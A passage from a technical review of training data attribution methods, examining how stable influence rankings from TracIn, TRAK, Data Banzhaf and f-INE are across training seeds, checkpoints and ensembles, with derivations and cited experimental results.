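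On MNIST, averaging raised the rank correlation for the ideal form of TracIn from 0.485 to 0.709, but the overlap of the top tenth fell slightly, to 18.6%. Class labels alone would produce similar values on this task, a rank correlation of 0.75 and an overlap of 20%. Averaging seems to have made the difference between zeros and ones clearer without establishing which images within each class matter most. The ideal form gives most of the credit to images that the network sees early, and 20 random orders may be too few to even out how early each of the 1,000 images appears.

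### Where the formula fails

The same experiment gives a direct check on the Spearman-Brown formula. The table compares the correlations that the formula predicts from the single-run Pearson correlations, with $K=20$, to those that Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured between their two averages.

| Method | MNIST, one run | Predicted for 20 | Measured | CoMNIST, one run | Predicted for 20 | Measured |
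|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.238 | 0.86 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.02 | −0.011 |
| TracIn, ideal form | 0.411 | 0.933 | 0.667 | 0.241 | 0.864 | 0.820 |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | 0.811 | 0.988 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.980 | 0.944 |
| Representer points | 0.896 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.958 | 0.865 |
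| Grad-Cos | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The predictions are accurate for representer points and Grad-Cos and too optimistic for all the other methods. For checkpoint TracIn, the formula predicts 0.988 with 20 runs, but the observed value is 0.939, which the formula predicts with only about four.

**Unequal scales.** The formula assumes that every run contributes equally to the average. Grad-Dot and TracIn multiply two gradients, so a network with larger gradients gives larger scores for all examples. Correlations between single runs ignore such differences in scale, but an average doesn't. If run $r$ multiplies both signal and noise by $c_r$, the average is only as reliable as one over

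$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_r c_r\big)^2}{\sum_r c_r^2}$$

equal runs. If one run in 20 has scores ten times as large as the others, this is $29^2/119$, or about seven. Grad-Cos divides by the lengths of the gradients and so doesn't have this problem, which fits its accurate predictions. Dividing each run's scores by their standard deviation before averaging should help the other methods. But the result is then an average of relative scores and no longer estimates a mean change in loss.

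The formula can overestimate the benefit of averaging runs when correlations differ between test images, because it is nonlinear and the published correlations are averages over 200 images. Suppose a quarter of the images had a single-run correlation of 0.95 and the rest had zero. The average would be 0.24, and the formula would predict 0.86 for 20 runs. But the first group would have little room to improve and the rest would stay at zero, so the average would reach only 0.25. Leave-one-out on MNIST may be a milder case, since removal effects are clear for some test images and lost in noise for most.

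The single-run figure for leave-one-out is also doubtful. The Pearson correlation was 0.043 when only the initial weights changed and 0.112 when only the data order changed. From those values, the formula predicts 0.47 and 0.72 for 20 runs, and the measured 0.595 lies between them.

**Extreme scores.** Averaging works only if the noise has a finite variance. Influence functions can give arbitrarily large scores when the curvature is close to $-\lambda$, and in theory the distribution of these scores has such heavy tails that it has no mean. The average of 20 such scores varies about as much as a single score, because the largest one dominates. This probably explains why averaging over 20 runs did not improve influence functions. Taking the median over runs would reduce the effect of extreme scores, and stronger damping would prevent many of them, but Karthikeyan and Søgaard tried neither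 in this test.

Comparing two averages can't reveal an error common to every run. All 40 models had the same architecture, batch size and other settings, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote that the models may not be an unbiased sample of possible models. If the batch size raises the scores of certain images, both averages include that effect. The averaged rankings would then agree with each other but might still change if another team trained with larger batches.

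### Checkpoints of one run

Averaging over checkpoints of one run takes less compute than averaging over separate runs. Karthikeyan and Søgaard point out that the checkpoint form of TracIn does this for Grad-Dot, so their data can be used to compare the two kinds of averaging.

| Scores compared | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, top-tenth overlap | CoMNIST, Pearson | CoMNIST, top-tenth overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
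| Grad-Dot, one run | 0.759 | 57.8% | 0.532 | 64.5% |
| Checkpoint TracIn, one run | 0.811 | 62.4% | 0.710 | 61.2% |
| Grad-Dot, 20 runs | 0.960 | 87.3% | 0.865 | 77.9% |
| Checkpoint TracIn, 20 runs | 0.939 | 81.7% | 0.944 | 83.0% |

Adding checkpoints raised the overlap by about five points on MNIST and lowered it by about three on CoMNIST. Both changes are small enough to be noise. Averaging Grad-Dot over 20 runs raised the overlap by 29 points on MNIST and 13 on CoMNIST. Adding checkpoints improved the correlations more than the overlap, especially on CoMNIST, so it may make the ranking as a whole more stable without making the top much more stable.

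Checkpoints are weaker replicates because they share a history, and a solution that the network settles on early persists through the later ones. To describe this, split the noise into a part that is the same at every checkpoint of a run, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and a part that differs between checkpoints, with variance $\sigma_w^2$. With $C$ checkpoints from each of $K$ runs, the variance of the averaged noise is

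$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{C}\right).$$

Saving more checkpoints per run shrinks only the second term, so the noise variance can't fall below $\sigma_b^2/K$. If the shared values have a variance of 1 and both noise terms have a variance of 2, a single checkpoint has a reliability of 0.20. Averaging 20 sets of scores raises the reliability to 0.32 with 20 checkpoints from one run, 0.67 with four checkpoints from each of five runs, and 0.83 with one checkpoint from each of 20 runs.

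They don't cost the same, though. If training a model costs $T$ and scoring all examples at one checkpoint costs $G$, the total is $K(T+CG)$. For a fixed budget, the noise is smallest when

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,T}{\sigma_b^2\,G}}.$$

When the noise terms are equal and training takes 16 times as much compute as scoring, four checkpoints per run is the best choice. A team without enough compute for a second run can only add replicates by using more checkpoints from the first.

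The variance formula underestimates the variance that remains after averaging because it treats the checkpoint noise as independent. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so they share much of their noise. Widely spaced checkpoints are less alike, but influence changes during training, so an average over early and late checkpoints measures something different from a score computed on the final model.

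In August 2026, Nishida and colleagues measured how much their ranking of text sequences depends on exactly when training ends. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they replaced the final weights, from step 143,000, with those from step 140,000 and ranked the same 1,000 sequences again, in each of five periods of training. On average, the two rankings shared 97% of their top 5%, or about 49 of 50 sequences, and had a rank correlation of 0.997.

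The ranking is therefore insensitive to exactly where a run stops. But both end points come from one run, and weights that give nearly identical rankings provide almost no independent evidence. When Nishida and colleagues moved the end point much earlier, to steps between 30,000 and 120,000, the rankings changed markedly. The test does not estimate how many sequences would keep their places with another seed.

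### Ensembles in TRAK

TRAK's definition includes averaging over models. Park and colleagues argue that differences between seeds can't, by definition, be explained by the training data, and that averaging over an ensemble smooths them out. Their averaging differs from a plain average in two ways.

TRAK averages the part of the score that compares gradients and the factor $1-p_j$ separately, then multiplies the two averages. On CIFAR-2, the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, this gave a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging the complete scores. The product of the averages leaves out any correlation between the two factors, so it isn't exactly the expected single-model score.

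Second, each model trains on a different random half of the data. If two photographs are near-duplicates, about a quarter of the models see only the first and another quarter only the second, so the influence of each can be measured without the other. This deals with the masking that makes leave-one-out effects so small, but the models then differ in their data as well as their seeds.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK with ensembles of one to 100 models. On CIFAR-2, its LDS was 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. TracIn's LDS was only 0.056 after averaging over 100 models, lower than TRAK's with one. The relation between reliability and validity explains both results. Validity is the product of the square root of the reliability and the correlation of expected influence with the average removal effect. Averaging raises the first factor towards one but doesn't change the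 second, so a method whose expected score correlates weakly with the average removal effect stays inaccurate however many models are averaged.

For TRAK, checkpoints were a better substitute for runs than the MNIST comparison suggests. Park and colleagues kept the number of checkpoints at 100 and varied the number of runs that produced them.

| Independent runs on CIFAR-10 | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
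|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 6 | about 17 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |

Ten runs did almost as well as 100, with a tenth of the training. One reason may be that the published algorithm draws a new random projection for each model it scores. If each checkpoint counts as a model, 100 checkpoints average out the noise of 100 projections, even if they come from five runs. By contrast, TracIn in the same study improved when averaged over separately trained models, but hardly improved with extra checkpoints from each run.

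Accuracy falls more steeply below ten runs than the variance formula predicts, probably because using 20 checkpoints per run includes some from early in training, when the network still performed poorly. In a separate test with 100 models, scores from networks trained for only one epoch, a single pass through the data, had an LDS of 0.100. The LDS rose to 0.204 after five epochs, 0.293 after 15 and 0.308 after 25. Stopping at 15 epochs therefore kept 95% of the 25-epoch LDS with 60% of the training, which is another way to free up computation for a larger ensemble.

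### Forecasting a large ensemble

Vary and colleagues showed in November 2026 how to predict the accuracy of a large ensemble from a small one. Let $c$ be the ratio of noise to signal in the predictions of a single member, where the signal is what an infinitely large ensemble would predict. If $K$ members have a noise-corrected LDS of $\rho_K$, the forecast for $E$ members is

$$\rho_E=\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

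They estimate $c$ by taking the difference between two members' predictions for each random subset of the data. The signal cancels, and half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of one member. Like their noise correction, the formula applies to Pearson's correlation. Suppose an ensemble of two members has an LDS of 0.30 and $c$ is 3. Ten members should then reach about 0.42, and no ensemble should exceed 0.47. A researcher who needs 0.60 would know after two models that they need a better method.

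Forecasts from two members were within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2, except for TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one model per member. In that case, two members were too noisy to estimate $c$ well, so the forecast required five.

These are results about accuracy, and neither Park and colleagues nor Vary and colleagues report how much of the top of the list two ensembles share. For methods that add up scores, though, $c$ also determines reliability. Summing the scores over random halves of the data multiplies the variance of the shared values and that of the noise by the same factor, $n/4$. The factor cancels, so

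$$c=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},\qquad R_E=\frac{1}{1+c/E}.$$

The right-hand side is the Spearman-Brown formula in another form. With $c=3$, two single-model rankings should correlate at 0.25, and two ten-model averages at 0.77.

If we apply this to the published results for TRAK on CIFAR-2, the rise in LDS from 0.096 with one model to 0.516 with 100 implies that $c$ is about 39. The same value gives 0.205 for five models, close to the published 0.203. The reliability of TRAK scores would then be only 0.025 with one model and about 0.72 with 100, and reaching 0.9 would take about 350 models. If the scores were normally distributed, two ensembles of 100 models would share about 48% of the examples in their top tenths.

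This is a rough estimate. The noise includes the random halves and projections as well as the seeds, and TRAK's scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which could make the top of the ranking more stable. But the estimate suggests that an ensemble can have a fairly good LDS while its top-ranked examples are still changing.

### Cheaper ensembles

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, looked for ways to build an ensemble without training every member from scratch.

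Deng and colleagues' first method uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally during training to prevent overfitting. They apply it again during attribution, switching off 10% of the units in certain layers. Each random selection produces a slightly different model, and they average the scores over many selections. This needs no additional training or storage.

They tested the method with TRAK on three small image classifiers, each trained on 5,000 images, and on a network that generates piano music. For the image classifiers, five models with dropout had a higher LDS than 25 independent models without it, which reduces the number of models to train by 80%. For the music network, one model with dropout did better than ten without. On MNIST, one model with dropout also matched ten independent models for influence functions and Grad-Dot, and matched five for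 Grad-Cos.

Dropout doesn't reduce attribution time, since every variant needs its own gradients. Deng and colleagues found that for TRAK they could use the variants only to calculate the factor $1-p_j$ and take the gradients from the original models. This roughly halved the attribution time with similar accuracy.

The second method trains a base model for half the usual time and then fine-tunes several copies with LoRA, each on a random half of the data. For the music model, one base with three LoRA copies matched five independent models. The LoRA setup took 78.4% less training time and 60.5% less attribution time, and stored 79.6% fewer parameters.

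The effect of these methods on reproducibility is less clear. Variants of one base model share that model's history, just as checkpoints do. In the variance formula, they reduce $\sigma_w^2/C$ but not $\sigma_b^2$, so an ensemble built on a single base would keep all the noise from that base. The higher LDS could come from either factor in the relation between reliability and validity. The variants may cancel random noise, or averaging over them may give a better influence score for that particular model. In the second case, two ensembles built on different bases could be more accurate than before but agree no better.

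Deng and colleagues report only the LDS. Anyone who already has two base models could build an ensemble on each and compare the top-ranked examples from the two ensembles. This would require no further training with dropout and only a little with LoRA.

### Scores that need hundreds of models

Some scores are averages over models by definition. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define how strongly a language model memorises a document $x$ as

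$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(S,x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(S,x)\big],$$

where $M(S,x)$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that a model trained on the random subset $S$ predicts correctly. The first average is over subsets that contain $x$ and the second over subsets that don't. Measuring the accuracy on another text instead gives the influence of $x$ on that text.

For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents. Every model provides a measurement for every document, because each document is either in that model's random subset or not.

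About 100 of the 400 models contain a given document and 300 don't. If the accuracy on the document varies between models with a standard deviation of $d$, the standard error of its score is

$$d\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{300}}\approx0.115\,d.$$

With a standard deviation of five percentage points, the standard error is about 0.6 points. That is small enough to distinguish a document with a score of 0.65 from one with a score of 0.04, but far too large to order two near-identical stock-market notices in the same collection, which scored 0.0361 and 0.0356. Training on random halves of the data would make the standard error about 13% smaller for the same number of models, but would double the amount of data each model trains on.

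Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, needed even more models for their consistency score, or C-score. An image's C-score is the probability that a network classifies it correctly without having trained on it, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Typical images have high scores, and odd or wrongly labelled ones have low scores. Calculating the scores directly for CIFAR-10 would have required more than two trillion models. By reusing each model for all the images it hadn't seen, they needed only 2,000 for each of nine training-set sizes. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they used only one size and trained 2,000 copies of ResNet-50, each on a random 70% of the images.

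Each ImageNet picture was missing from the training data of about 600 of these networks, so the standard error of its estimated probability is at most $0.5/\sqrt{600}$, or about two percentage points.

The number of networks required depends heavily on which part of the ranking matters. Suppose the probability that a network correctly classifies an image it hasn't seen has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across images. The results from a single network then have a reliability of $0.09/0.21$, or 0.43. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.95 requires 26 networks that haven't seen the image, which means training about 87 networks on random 70% subsets. But separating an image with a probability of 0.99 from one with 0.98 by two standard errors requires about 1,180 such networks, or roughly 3,900 trained in all. Two rankings can therefore correlate highly overall even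 if the order of the most typical images is arbitrary.

### When the average describes no model

Averaging hides how much the scores vary, and the averaged ranking may not match the ranking of any actual model. Li and Ni accept that different seeds may find different solutions, and they define the target value as an average over those solutions.

Suppose half of all runs produce models that recognise antelopes mainly by their horns, and the other half produce models that recognise them mainly by the grassland. Photograph A shows the horns clearly and has an influence of 10 in the first half of the runs and 0 in the second. Photograph C is mostly grassland and has an influence of 0 in the first half and 10 in the second. Photograph B shows both and has an influence of 6 in every run. The averages are 5 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, so B ranks first on average even though it ranks second in every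 run.

The averaged ranking is still right for retraining with a new seed, since removing B should have an average effect of 6, compared with 5 for A or C. But in any existing model, the most influential photograph is A or C, not B.

The mean can also hide an example that matters in every run. If a photograph has an influence of +10 in half the runs and −10 in the other half, its mean influence is zero, and it would fall to the middle of the list with the images that never matter.

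Researchers can address both problems and still use averages, because the $K$ runs already contain the missing information. They can report the standard deviation of each example's scores next to the mean, or the share of runs in which the example made the top $k$. Photographs A and C would each come first in half the runs, which suggests that there are two kinds of solution. In their test with planted marks, Karthikeyan and Søgaard similarly plotted the lowest and highest results from 20 individual models around the average, and found that the results varied widely.

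More runs make the average more precise but don't narrow this spread. With 36 runs, the standard error of photograph A's average influence is about 0.8, but its influence in the next run will still be either 0 or 10.

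## Definitions of influence designed to withstand training noise

Researchers can make an influence score less noisy by averaging more, or they can rank a different quantity whose order the same noise is less likely to change. Pooling scores by mechanism, as in the tests on a tabular model, is a simple version of the second approach. Data Banzhaf and f-INE go further and redefine influence. Data Banzhaf changes which subsets of the training data count towards an example's value, while f-INE measures how clearly an example's effect stands out from the ordinary variation between runs.

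### Values averaged over subsets

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, start from a utility function $U(S)$, the performance of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the training data. They use accuracy on held-out data, though the utility could also be the model's output for a single photograph. The marginal contribution of example $j$ to a subset that doesn't contain it is

$$U(S\cup\{j\})-U(S).$$

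This depends on the rest of the subset, since a near-duplicate of something in $S$ adds little. A semivalue is a weighted average of an example's marginal contributions over all subsets, in which a subset's weight depends only on its size. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the subset that contains every other example. Data Shapley gives each subset size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight:

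$$B_j=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni j}\big[U(S\cup\{j\})-U(S)\big].$$

The formula comes from the study of voting power, where Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964. Banzhaf values generally don't add up to the utility of the full dataset, as Shapley values do. That property is useful for dividing a payment but doesn't matter for a ranking.

Most subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it. In a dataset of 2,000 examples, nearly all subsets contain between 900 and 1,100. The Banzhaf value therefore measures what an example adds to models trained on a random half of the data. This may differ from the effect of removing the example from the full dataset.

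### The safety margin

Training on the same subset $S$ with a different seed gives a different accuracy $U(S)$, so every $U(S)$ contains noise. Wang and Jia calculate how much noise it takes to reverse the ranking of two examples.

Wang and Jia first set aside near-ties, which any noise can reverse. Examples $i$ and $j$ are $\tau$-distinguishable if, at every subset size, adding $i$ gives on average at least $\tau$ more utility than adding $j$. The safety margin is the size of the smallest perturbation of the utilities that can tie or reverse at least one such pair. They measure a perturbation's size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in utility over all $2^n$ subsets.

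| Value | Subsets that count | Safety margin | Margin with 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Only the largest | $\tau$ | $\tau$ |
| Shapley | Each size equally | $\tau(n-1)\Big/\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}$ | $5.8\,\tau$ |
| Banzhaf | Each subset equally | $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ | $16\,\tau$ |

One formula gives all three margins. The difference between the values of $i$ and $j$ is a weighted average of $U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})$ over the subsets $S$ that contain neither. If the weights $p(S)$ add up to one, the margin is

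$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_S p(S)^2}}.$$

Leave-one-out puts its entire weight of one on a single comparison, so changing that comparison is enough to reverse the order of the pair. The sum of squares is smallest when all $2^{n-2}$ weights are equal, which gives the Banzhaf margin. The most efficient way to reverse a ranking is to change the utilities that carry the most weight, and when the weights are equal, no utility carries more than another. Some semivalues that weight odd and even subset sizes differently have the same margin, but Wang and Jia see no natural reason to use them.

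The published margins are all too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because noise can change both utilities in a comparison. Suppose accuracy is 0.79 without $i$ and 0.80 without $j$. Moving both to 0.795 produces a tie with a perturbation of size 0.007, whereas moving only one requires 0.01. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so the Banzhaf value still has the largest margin.

The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with $n$, but so does the total noise from training. If training adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every utility, the whole perturbation has a size of about $s\,2^{n/2}$. This equals the published margin when $s=\tau/2$ and the corrected one when $s$ is about $\tau/3$, so the guarantee covers noise of up to a half or a third of the gap between two examples. In a dataset of thousands of images, that gap might be a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy,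 while a new seed can easily change accuracy by a whole point.

But this guarantee covers the worst case, in which every error pushes the pair towards a reversal. Independent errors would mostly cancel in the exact Banzhaf difference, which averages $2^{n-2}$ comparisons, but computing it would require a trained model for every subset. In practice, stability depends on how many subsets researchers sample and how efficiently they use the results.

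### Agreement between five runs on CIFAR-10

Wang and Jia tested this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabeled. They sampled 50,000 subsets each for the Banzhaf and Shapley values, using the sampling method suited to each value. For leave-one-out, they used the same number of utility measurements, including repeats. They trained five small convolutional networks on each subset, with different seeds, and calculated five sets of values.

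The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. For leave-one-out and Shapley, less than 10% of the examples in the top $k$% stayed there in all five runs, for any $k$ up to 50. If the rankings were random, about 6% of the top half would stay there in all five runs. The Banzhaf lists were much more consistent, though the paper shows this only in a plot.

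The wrong labels account for part of the agreement between runs. If a ranking only separated the mislabelled tenth from the rest, with a random order within each group, two runs would have a rank correlation of 0.27. For the 20 images in the paper's plots, five of which are mislabelled, the correlation would be 0.56. The Banzhaf correlation is well above both figures.

The appendix confirms that all five runs used the same sampled subsets, so only the training noise varied. An image that happened to land in unusually good subsets got a high value in every run, which inflated the correlation between runs. This inflation is small if the images' effects on accuracy simply add up. The variance from sampling is then about $n/m$ times the variance of the values, where $m$ is the number of subsets. Here that ratio is 2,000/50,000, or 4%, so drawing new subsets for each run would lower the correlation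 only from 0.856 to about 0.82. The drop could be larger if accuracy depends heavily on particular combinations of images.

Much of the gap between Banzhaf and Shapley probably comes from how Wang and Jia estimated them. Their Banzhaf estimates, like the memorisation scores of Zhang and colleagues, compare models trained with and without an image, so every trained model contributes to the value of every image. Their Shapley estimator adds images one at a time in random order, so training 50,000 models gives only about 25 measurements per image.

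If the noise in one model's accuracy has standard deviation $s$, the noise in an image's value has a standard deviation of about $0.009\,s$ for Banzhaf and $0.28\,s$ for Shapley, so its variance is about 1,000 times larger for Shapley. Increasing the variance of the Banzhaf noise 1,000-fold would lower its correlation from 0.856 to about 0.006. The whole gap could therefore come from the estimators, even if the two definitions were equally robust. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend on the estimators, and they used the best one known for each value.

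The efficient estimator is still an advantage of the Banzhaf value, because Wang and Jia show that the same approach doesn't work for Shapley values. They also tested exact values, which need no estimator, on ten synthetic examples with added Gaussian noise, and the Banzhaf ranking was again the most stable.

Data Banzhaf still averages over many training runs, but it trains on different subsets of the data instead of repeating runs on one dataset. Each of the five rankings needed 50,000 trained networks. Wang and Jia note that the Banzhaf value is equivalent to a datamodel fitted without regularisation to random halves of the data. Datamodels predicted the effects of removing groups of images well, which suggests that Banzhaf values can be informative as well as stable.

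Wang and Jia's results on finding wrong labels are mixed. They flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. Banzhaf had the best score on six datasets. On a CIFAR-10 task, about 22% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled, compared with 15% for Shapley and 10% expected by chance. On a fraud dataset, Shapley did better, with 65% compared with 47% for Banzhaf.

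### Noise that depends on the subset

Li and Yu (2023, *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*) dispute the claim that the Banzhaf value is always the most robust choice. The worst-case analysis behind that claim ignores the structure of the noise, but real noise may depend on the subset. For instance, small training sets may give more variable models than large ones.

The weighted Banzhaf values are a wider family that average an example's marginal contribution over random subsets, which include each of the other examples with probability $w$. The ordinary Banzhaf value has $w=0.5$, and leave-one-out has $w=1$. At $w=0$, the value compares a model trained on that one example with an untrained model. The efficient estimator works for every $w$ between 0 and 1.

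Li and Yu describe the noise with three numbers. The covariance between the noise in $U(S)$ and $U(T)$ is a product with one factor per training example: $\sigma_{22}$ if the example is in both subsets, $\sigma_{11}$ if it is in neither, and $\sigma_{12}$ if it is in only one. Noise shrinks as the training set grows if $\sigma_{22}$ is smaller than $\sigma_{11}$. When $\sigma_{12}$ is smaller than both, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

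$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_{11}-\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11}+\sigma_{22}-2\sigma_{12}}.$$

This gives the ordinary Banzhaf value only if $\sigma_{11}=\sigma_{22}$. With $\sigma_{11}=1.5$, $\sigma_{22}=0.5$ and $\sigma_{12}=0.2$, the best $w$ is 0.81, which favours the larger, less noisy subsets. "Most robust" here means that the values have the least worst-case uncertainty. This criterion accounts only for noise, but a stable ranking also depends on how far apart the examples' values are.

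Li and Yu also compared rankings from ten seeds on real datasets, trying 21 settings of $w$. The table gives the average rank correlation over the 45 pairs of seeds for six of the 20 datasets they report. The last column shows which $w$ was best at finding wrong labels.

| Dataset | Most consistent $w$ | Correlation at that $w$ | Banzhaf | Shapley | Best $w$ for finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
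| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 | 0.05 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 | 0.05 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| bioresponse | 0.00 | 0.997 | 0.948 | 0.122 | 0.05 |

The ordinary Banzhaf value was the most consistent on only one of the 20 datasets, letter. Choosing the best of 21 settings after seeing the results favours the weighted version, and on MNIST the gap between the two is within the variation that Li and Yu report. But the gap on the gas dataset is far too large to be explained by that choice. The ordinary Banzhaf value was still much more consistent than Shapley on every dataset.

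The formula for $w^*$ isn't yet a practical way to choose the weight. Li and Yu could fit their noise model to real training only with ten training examples, and the formula then gave a weight of 0.53 for both datasets they show. For one of them, phoneme, the most consistent setting with 1,000 examples was 0.85.

On all 20 datasets, the most consistent $w$ differed from the one that was best at finding wrong labels. In an extreme case, Bioresponse, the correlation of 0.997 comes from models trained on one example each. Results from such models may be very repeatable, but they can't be used to measure how that example contributes alongside others.

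Even without training noise, semivalue rankings depend on the utility function, which is how researchers measure performance. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) reports that switching between reasonable utility functions moved between 2% and 5% of all examples into or out of the bottom tenth. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) reports that Banzhaf rankings withstood such changes much better than Shapley rankings on a dataset of Titanic passengers, but about equally well on a breast-cancer dataset.

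### Effects that differ between runs

Data Banzhaf still ranks examples by their average effect. Panda and colleagues argue that an average can't always show which of two examples matters more. In one case they give, removing $d_1$ raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing $d_2$ raises it by one point but only in a tenth of runs, so the average gain is 0.1 points for both.

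Which example is better to remove depends on the purpose, and more precise averages wouldn't change that. Removing $d_1$ is better for someone who plans to retrain once and wants a dependable improvement. If they can train ten models and keep the best, removing $d_2$ is better, because the chance of getting the full point at least once is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

f-INE therefore defines influence through a hypothesis test. Suppose someone sees a result from a trained model, such as its loss on a test example, and has to decide whether the training data included a set of examples $S$. The null hypothesis is that it did. A false alarm means rejecting this when $S$ was present, and a miss means accepting it when $S$ was absent. The trade-off function $T(\alpha)$ gives the lowest possible miss rate for a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. The easier it is to tell the two kinds of run apart,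 the lower the curve and the greater the influence of $S$.

These curves can cross, in which case neither example is more influential at every false-alarm rate. Suppose that accuracy in the example above has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test detects the removal of $d_2$ in 9% of runs and of $d_1$ in only 2%, because the occasional large gain stands out. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, it detects the removal of $d_1$ in 42% of runs and of $d_2$ in 37%.

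Mlodozeniec and colleagues' distributional attribution can rank examples by their effect on the mean, the variance or the whole distribution of outputs. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution mainly made the predictions more uncertain, so a different example had the largest effect on the mean.

### How the Gaussian limit restores an order

Panda and colleagues recover a single ranking by treating training as a long series of small updates. They adapt a result from differential privacy, a field that measures how much a computation reveals about one person's data. If each update gives only a little evidence about whether $S$ was present, using all the updates to tell whether it was present becomes approximately equivalent to telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean $\mu$, both with variance 1. This resembles the central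 limit theorem, under which sums of many small random effects become approximately normal.

For a test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$,

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A test with 5% false alarms and 50% misses gives a $\mu$ of 1.64. Gaussian trade-off curves with different positive values of $\mu$ never cross between their end points, so sorting by $\mu$ gives a complete ranking. The sign of $\mu$ shows the direction of the effect.

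The order depends on the limit being a good approximation, which requires that no single update contribute much of the evidence. An effect that appears in only a tenth of runs, like that of $d_2$, may not meet this condition, since an early step could determine which of two solutions the network reaches. The result for combined updates is also only an upper bound on how easily an observer can tell the runs apart, so two examples could have clearly ordered bounds while their actual curves for the final model cross.

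The limit doesn't resolve the choice between a dependable gain and an occasional large one, because it applies when the curves have the same shape, in which case the choice doesn't arise.

### Estimating influence from one run

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of trainings with and without $S$. f-INE estimates it from a single run in five steps:

1. Train the model on the full dataset, including $S$, and stop at regular intervals, such as after each epoch.
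2. At each stop, take a random batch of training examples, add $S$, and calculate the average dot product of their gradients with the test example's gradient.
3. Do the same for another random batch without $S$.
4. Train a second model from different initial weights, and subtract its gradient similarities from both sets of measurements to reduce trends over training.
5. Try many thresholds for separating the two sets, calculate $\mu$ for each, and keep the value furthest from zero.

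The approach borrows from privacy audits that use the steps of one run as repeated trials. Using steps this way works best when training adds fresh random noise at every step, as differentially private training does. In ordinary training, the steps share the same initial weights and depend on earlier updates. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that successive steps are "not strictly independent". Subtracting the second model's measurements may remove a common trend, but it can't show which solutions other seeds would have reached.

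Steps within a run are therefore poor substitutes for separate runs, as are checkpoints in an average. If $d_2$ matters in only a tenth of runs, a single run usually won't show its effect, no matter how many checkpoints it includes.

The comparison in f-INE also differs from its definition, because both sets of measurements come from a model that trained on $S$ throughout, and $S$ is missing only from the extra batches. f-INE therefore measures whether $S$ stands out from other training data rather than the effect of never training on it.

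Taking the most extreme estimate of $\mu$ over many thresholds will also usually give an uninfluential example a score well away from zero. For example, if $S$ has no effect and there are 100 independent measurements of each kind, the estimate of $\mu$ at a threshold with 5% false alarms still has a standard error of about 0.3.

### Variability on Llama-3.1-8B

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to LIMA, a collection of instructions and responses, and did the same for abortion. Fine-tuning on this data made the model more negative about both subjects. They trained with three seeds, saved 100 checkpoints per run, and compared f-INE with LESS, which uses the average gradient similarity.

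The coefficient of variation of an example's scores across the seeds, averaged over the full dataset, was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. It was also lower among the top-ranked examples at every cut-off tested.

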